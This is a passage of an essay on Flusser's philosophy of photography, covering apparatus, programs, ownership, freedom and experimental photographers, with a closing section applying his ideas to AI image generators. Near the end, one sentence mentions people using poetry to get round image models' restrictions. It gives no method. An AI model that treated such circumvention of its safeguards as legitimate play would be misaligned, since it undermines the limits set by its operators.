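So Flusser's conclusion depends on whether people can keep reducing the risk quickly enough or shut the apparatus down first. He explicitly leaves human intervention out of his definition, so the war is inevitable only in a system without people. In September 1983, four months after the German edition came out, a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, an accident much like the kind Flusser feared. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, a functionary in Flusser's terms, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one.

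### Programs above programs

Flusser places the camera's program in a hierarchy of programs. The photographic industry programmed the camera, the industrial complex programmed the industry, and the socio-economic system programmed the industrial complex. Flusser calls each higher program a metaprogram. He thinks there is no highest program, so the people who write a program are themselves functionaries of the one above it.

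He concludes from this that nobody owns an apparatus in the sense of programming it for private purposes. His second reason is that value has moved from hardware to software, and power has moved with it, "from the owners of the objects to the programmers and operators" (the 1984 text). He points to Japan, which had few raw materials but had grown powerful by processing information.

The hierarchy doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A camera company tells its engineers what to build, but a socio-economic system "programs" an industry only in the loose sense that prices, laws and competitors limit what its managers can do. A landlord is also limited by laws and interest rates but still owns the house. The move to software doesn't end ownership either. When IBM released its personal computer in 1981, Microsoft kept the right to sell the operating system to other manufacturers, and it became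 far richer than most of the firms that made the machines. This supports Flusser's claim that value had moved to software, but Microsoft could profit only because it owned the program.

Flusser anticipates a Marxist objection. In his version of it, people invented apparatus to free themselves from work, capitalists took them over, and critics should now expose the interests behind each photograph, such as those of Kodak's shareholders. On this view, describing apparatus as independent giants only helps the capitalists hide. Flusser answers that apparatus are stupid giants, far below human beings. Their inventors wanted them to run without human intervention and succeeded, so the inventors' intentions no longer explain what they do. He argues that critics who look for someone to blame overlook this automation, and he mocks the Frankfurt School for finding ever larger spectres behind the images.

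He names none of these critics, but Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno had made the objection in the 1940s, in their chapter on the culture industry. They complained that people with a stake in the industry tended to explain it by its technology and left out the economic power of those who controlled that technology. Van der Meulen thinks Flusser updated this chapter for a post-industrial society by replacing "industry" with "program". This change also leaves out the people Horkheimer and Adorno held responsible.

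Van der Meulen also finds Flusser's views close to Norbert Wiener's. Wiener wrote in 1948 that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the computer would devalue the brain. But he proposed as a remedy a society based on values "other than buying and selling", which puts him closer to the Marxists than to Flusser on this point.

The history of Kodak's colour film partly supports both sides. For decades the company balanced its film using reference pictures of light-skinned women, and dark skin came out badly. Perhaps nobody intended this, and photographers all over the world passed on the fault without knowing where it came from, as Flusser would expect. Yet Kodak could correct it, and did so partly because makers of chocolate and wooden furniture complained about how the film reproduced brown. Explaining the change therefore requires knowing who could put pressure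 on the company.

*It's a Mistake to Mistake Content for Content*, an essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, applies Flusser's terms to Twitter. Users shape their writing to the 140-character limit, and the more they tweet, whatever they say, the more they enrich the program and raise the share price. In 2022 Elon Musk bought the company, dismissed about half of its staff within weeks and let many banned users return. His control over the company is hard to reconcile with Flusser's claim that no one can own an apparatus. Levi Strauss makes a related criticism, mainly of the 1985 sequel, that Flusser "vastly underestimated" how far the desire for control would persist in surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour.

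Flusser's text partly supports the Marxists. He writes in the sixth chapter that the programmers of information hold a "neo-imperialistic" power, and in the third that we should ask who programs an apparatus instead of who owns it. If programmers have power over other people, it is reasonable to ask who they are and what they want, even if they also answer to someone. Lenot notes that the Portuguese version adds an allusion to Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. The broom is as stupid as Flusser says apparatus are, but the apprentice started it, and the sorcerer knows how to stop it.

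### Other people's apparatus

Schwendener places Flusser in a long discussion of the apparatus that runs from Bertolt Brecht to Louis Althusser, Michel Foucault and Giorgio Agamben. These writers did not all mean the same thing by the word, and some of their apparent agreement is due to translation. Foucault's French word is *dispositif*. In a 1977 conversation he used it for a network that forms in response to some urgent need and may include buildings, laws, scientific statements and moral ideas, so no single device could be a *dispositif*. Like Flusser, Foucault doubted that such networks had an owner, but he thought they followed a strategy, whereas Flusser's apparatus operate by chance.

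Agamben widened the term in *What Is an Apparatus?* (2006) to include anything that can capture or direct the behaviour of living beings. His list includes pens, cigarettes, mobile phones and language itself. Flusser calls the writer a functionary of language only as an "anachronistic" example, because language simulates no organ and nobody built it from a scientific theory. Flusser's narrower definition is more useful for explaining what changed in the nineteenth century, since people had been talking and writing long before then.

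Brecht is the most useful comparison, because he thought people could change what an apparatus was for. In a 1932 text that van der Meulen discusses, he proposed turning radio from a means of distribution into a means of communication, so that listeners could also speak. Van der Meulen concludes that both Brecht and Flusser wanted a more active relationship between device and user, but they differ on what prevents it. Flusser says that one-way distribution is part of photography's program, as it is of radio's. When Brecht wrote, radio amateurs had been talking to one another for years, so the technology allowed conversation, but governments and broadcasters had decided that most people would only listen.

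## Playing against the apparatus

Flusser thinks that every philosophy is ultimately about freedom, and that apparatus change the question. People used to ask how anyone could be free if everything had a cause. The usual answer, as he simplifies it, was that causes are so complex that people can act as if nothing determined them. Flusser asks what room for freedom remains in a world of apparatus, where everything happens by chance and comes to nothing.

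Flusser looks to photographers for an answer because they already live as he expects everyone to live. They play with symbols, serve a device and produce objects of almost no value, yet they don't find this absurd.

### Four answers and two questions

In the last chapter, Flusser draws four answers about freedom from what photographers do. They can outwit an apparatus because it is stupid, smuggle human intentions into its program, and force it to produce something unforeseeable. They can also despise the apparatus and its products and care only about information. The 1984 text sums up freedom as "a strategy by which chance and necessity are submitted to human intention". Lenot's *Flusser and Photographers, Photographers and Flusser* takes this as an allusion to *Chance and Necessity* (1970), in which the biologist Jacques Monod explained evolution by random mutation and natural selection.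 Flusser kept a German copy of Monod's book in his travelling library.

Contempt for the camera is weak evidence of freedom, because someone could despise cameras and still take the usual holiday snaps. An unforeseeable picture is better evidence, because other people can look at it. Flusser admits that photographers would give these answers about freedom only if a philosopher pressed them. Otherwise they would say that they make art or contribute to science or politics. His one exception is the "experimental" photographers, who know that they are playing against the apparatus, though even they don't fully realise that they are answering a question about freedom.

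Flusser wants critics to ask of any photograph how far the photographer has bent the camera's program to a human intention, how far the camera has deflected that intention, and by what methods in each case. He thinks the best photographs are those in which the human intention prevails. According to him, photographers want to turn their concepts into images and live on in other people's memories, while the program "intends" to realise its possibilities and use people's reactions to improve itself. "Intends" is an odd word for something he calls stupid and unintentional, but he may only mean what the camera tends to produce when nobody resists it.

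To answer either question, a critic has to know what the photographer intended, which a single print may not reveal. A figure could be blurred on purpose or because the shutter was too slow. Flusser says that intention and program are joined in a photograph and that we can separate them only in theory. But in the fourth chapter he suggests that a series of photographs is better evidence. On a contact sheet, a critic may see the photographer move closer, wait for a passer-by and try a faster shutter speed.

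Flusser also warns that no escape lasts. A press photographer may try to slip personal views past a newspaper's editors, but they may notice and print the picture anyway because it enriches the paper. In the eighth chapter he extends this to all apparatus, which he says "automatically assimilate" (the 1984 text) attempts at liberation. Cross-processing is a good example from after his death. Some photographers used to get garish colours by developing film in chemicals meant for another kind, and when Instagram launched in 2010, it offered a similar look as a filter called X-Pro II.

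This shows only that repeating the earlier photographers' trick became redundant, not that they were unfree. The same happens without an apparatus, as when a poet's metaphor becomes a cliché.

### Inside or outside the program?

Flusser describes informative photographs in two incompatible ways. In the third and fourth chapters, photographers search for undiscovered virtualities inside the camera's program. In the eighth, they create situations that the program does not contain, and the 1984 lexicon defines a photographer as someone who tries to make photographs "with information not contained in the camera program". But Flusser also says that every photograph realises one of the program's virtualities. If so, no camera can take a picture from outside its program, and what his photographers attempt is impossible. Lenot quotes both descriptions on the same page without treating them as conflicting.

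They can be reconciled if "program" in the later chapters means what is probable, not everything that is possible. Suppose one snapshot in ten shows somebody smiling at the camera, and one in a million shows an unusual arrangement of light. By Shannon's measure, the smile carries about 3.3 bits of information and the unusual picture about 19.9. Both are possible, but only the smile is a common result of using the camera without much thought.

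This fits Flusser's definition of information and his definition of a program in the eighth chapter, which leaves out human intervention. One problem is that chance would eventually produce the unusual picture too, though most possible pictures would take so long to appear by chance that they never will. A harder problem is that a camera falling downstairs may also take an improbable picture, so freedom also requires somebody to intend the result or at least recognise its value.

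The program could also be the set of uses that the industry foresaw, which critics can look up in the manual. The Italian photography historian Roberta Valtorta told Lenot that experimental photographers do the opposite of what the manuals say. This reading also explains how the industry absorbs escapes, since a manufacturer can notice an unforeseen use and build it into the next model. But Flusser denies that the makers' intentions explain what apparatus do. An unforeseen use may also be pointless, such as using a camera as a doorstop, and a photographer who follows the manual exactly may still take a picture that nobody expected.

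A third reading is that photographers become free by reprogramming the camera. It takes "not contained in the camera program" literally, and the 1984 text supports it by allowing for photographers who build their own cameras. But Flusser says there that people who do this leave the photographic gesture, so this reading would explain the freedom of camera-builders, not of photographers. A home-made camera has limits too, and once its builder starts taking pictures with it, the original question returns. Flusser also left the passage out of the 1989 German edition, which would be strange if his whole account of freedom depended on it.

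Most of the book is defensible on the first reading, in which photographers search among the pictures a camera can take for those it would hardly ever take without them. Freedom is then a matter of degree, which suits a critic who asks "how far" but makes Flusser's talk of breaking through boundaries sound exaggerated. This reading also helps reconcile two of his claims. In the book, he says that all photographers together could never exhaust the program, but in a 1991 remark quoted by Lenot, he calls the camera the only image-making instrument "whose potential has been fully exploited". The later claim is plainly false of all possible pictures, but it could be true of the kinds of picture that still surprise people.

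### Shooting blind and shooting with a gun

Flusser first applied his theory to actual photographs in his 1983 introduction to Müller-Pohle's book *Transformance*. Müller-Pohle had taken 10,000 photographs while moving about, without planning them or looking through the viewfinder. He developed them, looked at them and only then chose which to keep. Flusser argued that a camera requires people to look first and press the button afterwards, and that Müller-Pohle had reversed the order.

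*Transformance* fits the idea of submitting chance to human intention, because the camera produced the accidents and Müller-Pohle chose among the pictures. But in *Towards a Philosophy of Photography*, published the same year, Flusser says that photographers who select pictures from a series only seem to escape the apparatus, since they still have to choose among separate, ready-made surfaces. If he is right, *Transformance* is less of an escape than his introduction to it suggests.

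Müller-Pohle took these photographs between 1979 and 1982, so he had started before he met Flusser in 1981. The two men influenced each other. According to Lenot, Flusser wrote in the 1985 sequel that the book would have been very different without Müller-Pohle's photographic and theoretical work, if he had written it at all.

The Catalan photographer Joan Fontcuberta, who became a friend of Flusser's in the 1980s, used the camera in the normal way. The twenty-eight photographs in his series *Herbarium* show what look like exotic plants, in the style of the botanical photographer Karl Blossfeldt. Fontcuberta had built the plants from scrap metal and plastic. In his preface, Flusser called the plants products of manipulated photographic information rather than of genetic mutation.

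But Fontcuberta did most of the manipulation in front of the lens, and the camera accurately recorded the scrap. *Herbarium* works against viewers' trust in scientific-looking photographs, and so against a channel of distribution more than a camera. It also shows that the world can be more than the "pretext" Flusser takes it for, since the joke depends on what was really there. Fontcuberta later dedicated his essay *The Kiss of Judas* to Flusser.

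The German photographer Gottfried Jäger began making what he called generative photography in the late 1960s, including abstract patterns made with a multi-pinhole camera. This work resembles the play Flusser describes, but Jäger can't have taken the idea from a book published in 1983. Flusser's influence on him came later. Jäger wrote about Flusser, and in 2001 called Flusser's sentence about freedom his intellectual legacy. According to Lenot, Flusser once joked to Jäger that photography had long been out of date but could still accomplish great things.

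Lenot has done the most to turn Flusser's few lines about experimental photographers into a field of study. He had collected many unusual photographs for a doctoral thesis and recalls "getting quite desperate" because he couldn't find a structure for them. He found one in the second-to-last paragraph of Flusser's book. He finished the thesis in 2016 and published it the next year as *Jouer contre les appareils* ("Playing against Apparatus"), a study of work since 1970 by about a hundred photographers, mostly European and American. He defines experimental photography as a deliberate, critical rejection of the apparatus's rules, in which the photographer questions at least one established parameter of the process.

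One of Lenot's most striking examples is Jean-François Lecourt, who fires a gun at a light-tight camera. The bullet makes the hole that lets in the light, and the film records Lecourt in the act of shooting. The shot replaces the lens, the shutter and the finger that presses the button. When Lecourt uses a simple box with photographic paper inside, the bullet also pierces the picture. Lenot compares the result with a 1975 essay in which Flusser imagined a camera that would work as a mirror and show photographers to themselves as they made decisions. Lenot doesn't claim that Lecourt knew the essay.

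Lenot's definition is closest to the idea that a program consists of foreseen uses, because it requires breaking rules but doesn't require the picture to be informative. Thomas Bachler also shoots at closed cameras. His pictures break the same rules as Lecourt's, but by Flusser's measure, whichever photographer's work a viewer sees second is less informative. Lenot also includes photograms, made by placing objects directly on photosensitive paper, though he concedes that they don't force a camera to do anything because they are made without one.

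The size of Lenot's group also does not show how much influence Flusser had, because few of these photographers had read him. Apart from Müller-Pohle and Fontcuberta, only Aïm Deüelle Lüski and Franco Vaccari mentioned him when Lenot interviewed them. Miroslav Tichý, a Czech like Flusser, built his own cameras and would perfectly illustrate the passage in the 1984 text, but Lenot thinks Flusser probably did not know of him. Tichý's first major international exhibition was in 2004, thirteen years after Flusser's death. A young photographer from the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais is a better example of Flusser's influence. He came across Flusser's work in class, built a camera obscura, drew on his first prints and then photographed them again. Maria Lília Leão described him in a letter to Flusser in October 1991, but by 2019 she had forgotten the photographer's name.

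Lenot suggests that digital photography freed film photographers to experiment because they no longer had to represent the world. The shift to digital also made their rebellion easier, since the industry they were defying had begun to lose interest in film. By the time the École Nationale Supérieure de la Photographie (2025) in Arles held a symposium called "Playing against the Apparatus", many of Flusser's readers had turned to a newer apparatus.

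### From shutter to prompt

Flusser used the term "artificial intelligence" from at least 1982 and applied it to the camera in a 1985 lecture. Lenot collected these uses for Flusser Studies' *Vilém Flusser and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and found that they have little to do with what people mean by AI today. The case for applying Flusser to systems that generate pictures from text prompts therefore depends on his concept of the apparatus.

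Much of Flusser's concept of the apparatus fits AI systems that respond to prompts. In *Vilém Flusser's Media Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhou Haining argues that people who write prompts become what Flusser called permutators, who select and combine what a system offers instead of creating from nothing. Like photographers, they control the input and choose among the outputs. Zhou adds that the apparatus also controls them, because they have to adapt what they put in and accept what comes out.

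An image model is even more opaque than a camera. Optical engineers understand lenses, but nobody can fully explain why a model turns a particular prompt into a particular picture. Müller-Pohle, who made the pictures for his recent book *Robots* with AI, calls such systems "super black boxes", according to Lenot and Baruch Gottlieb's *Introduction* to the issue. Flusser's account of feedback also applies to these systems. Midjourney, for example, has used people's ratings of its pictures to improve its models. Joanna Zylinska's *The Perception Machine* (2023), which combines Flusser's ideas with Paul Virilio's, describes a wider loop in which people's photographs feed the databases that companies use to generate new images.

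Flusser's account of the program's origin fits image models less well. Engineers design a camera by applying theories of optics, whereas an image model learns from existing pictures. Zylinska (2024), in *Diffused Seeing*, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step. Its training images come from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images gathered automatically from the web. The model's output therefore depends on what people have photographed and how they labelled it, as well as on scientific theory.

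Zylinska also finds Flusser's naive observer among the scientists who built such collections. Fei-Fei Li, who led an earlier one, ImageNet, was asked in 2019 why her team had used photographs. "We didn't really stop to think much about it," she replied, adding that they had probably wanted as realistic a representation of the world as possible.

The other difference is that no scene in front of a lens causes an AI image, so a generated lawn, unlike a photographed one, would look the same whatever the weather. In Flusser Studies, Nikoleta Kerinska argues that AI images replace direct visual reference to the world with a statistical recombination of existing pictures. Sofia Chefalo and Vinzenz Aubry describe an intermediate case, a Samsung phone that adds details to photographs of the moon that its lens never captured.

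For this reason, some of Flusser's claims are truer of image generators than of cameras. The world is little more than a pretext for a generated picture. His claim that each point in a program corresponds to one picture also fits image generators better. It fails for camera settings, but the same prompt, settings and random starting noise will normally produce the same generated picture again.

Prompting such a program with an odd request isn't enough to count as playing against it. When OpenAI introduced DALL·E 2 in 2022, it advertised the system with an image of an astronaut riding a horse, so the makers had foreseen requests for improbable scenes. Gabriel Philipson, Lenot and Victor Geuer look instead at people who deliberately make models fail, for instance by using poetry to get round their restrictions. This is closer to Müller-Pohle's blind shooting, although companies can study such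 tricks and block them in the next version.

Marcel Marburger, another contributor, doubts that AI can be creative at all, because programmed processes exclude surprise. This is hard to reconcile with Flusser's view that programs run by chance, or with Müller-Pohle, who calls the processes of his super black boxes "unpredictable". A stronger doubt is about how much the person contributes to the result. Daein Cheong, who made a photo-novel with an image generator, found that authorship moved from designing images to adjusting and selecting them. In *Flusser Studies*, Cheong asks whether artistic play in Flusser's sense is still possible. *Transformance* suggests that selection can be enough, but only if the person selecting has a purpose that the system doesn't already serve.

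Achim Mohné's experiment shows how a critic might check this. He gave a video generator the original 1812 text of the Grimms' "Little Red Riding Hood", section by section, instead of the usual descriptive prompts. According to the *Introduction*, the result had the soft light, gloomy forest and idealised figures of nineteenth-century illustration. The model may have deflected his intention, or the style may have been a reasonable match for an old text. He could find out by giving the model a modern story as well. Critics can investigate Flusser's two questions more easily with a generator than with a camera, because they can run the generator a thousand times with a plain prompt and see how far the artist's picture departs from the usual results.

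Other artists go beyond prompting and intervene in the collections of pictures that train the models. Julie Martin discusses two of them, Minne Atairu and Nora Al-Badri, in *Flusser Studies*. Both are closer to Flusser's camera-builder than to his photographer. *Diffused Seeing* leaves room for such attempts. In it, Zylinska takes seriously some critics' claim that generative AI is linked to nihilism or even fascism, but she asks whether it might also open "in a Flusserian vein, some emancipatory possibilities".

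*Prompt Culture* (2026), which draws on Flusser, relates prompting to the market economy as well as to language and visual culture. A user who outwits an online generator may be working for its owner, who can keep the prompt and learn from it. Giraud, in *Fantômes dans la machine (l’hypothèse de l’anabase)*, concludes that play is only a local solution now that apparatus are so closely connected, and proposes withdrawing from their view. As a compromise, the French artist Lionel Bayol-Thémines runs image models on his own equipment, which frees him from the online services' restrictions. He repeats carefully worded prompts until a picture goes wrong in a way that interests him.
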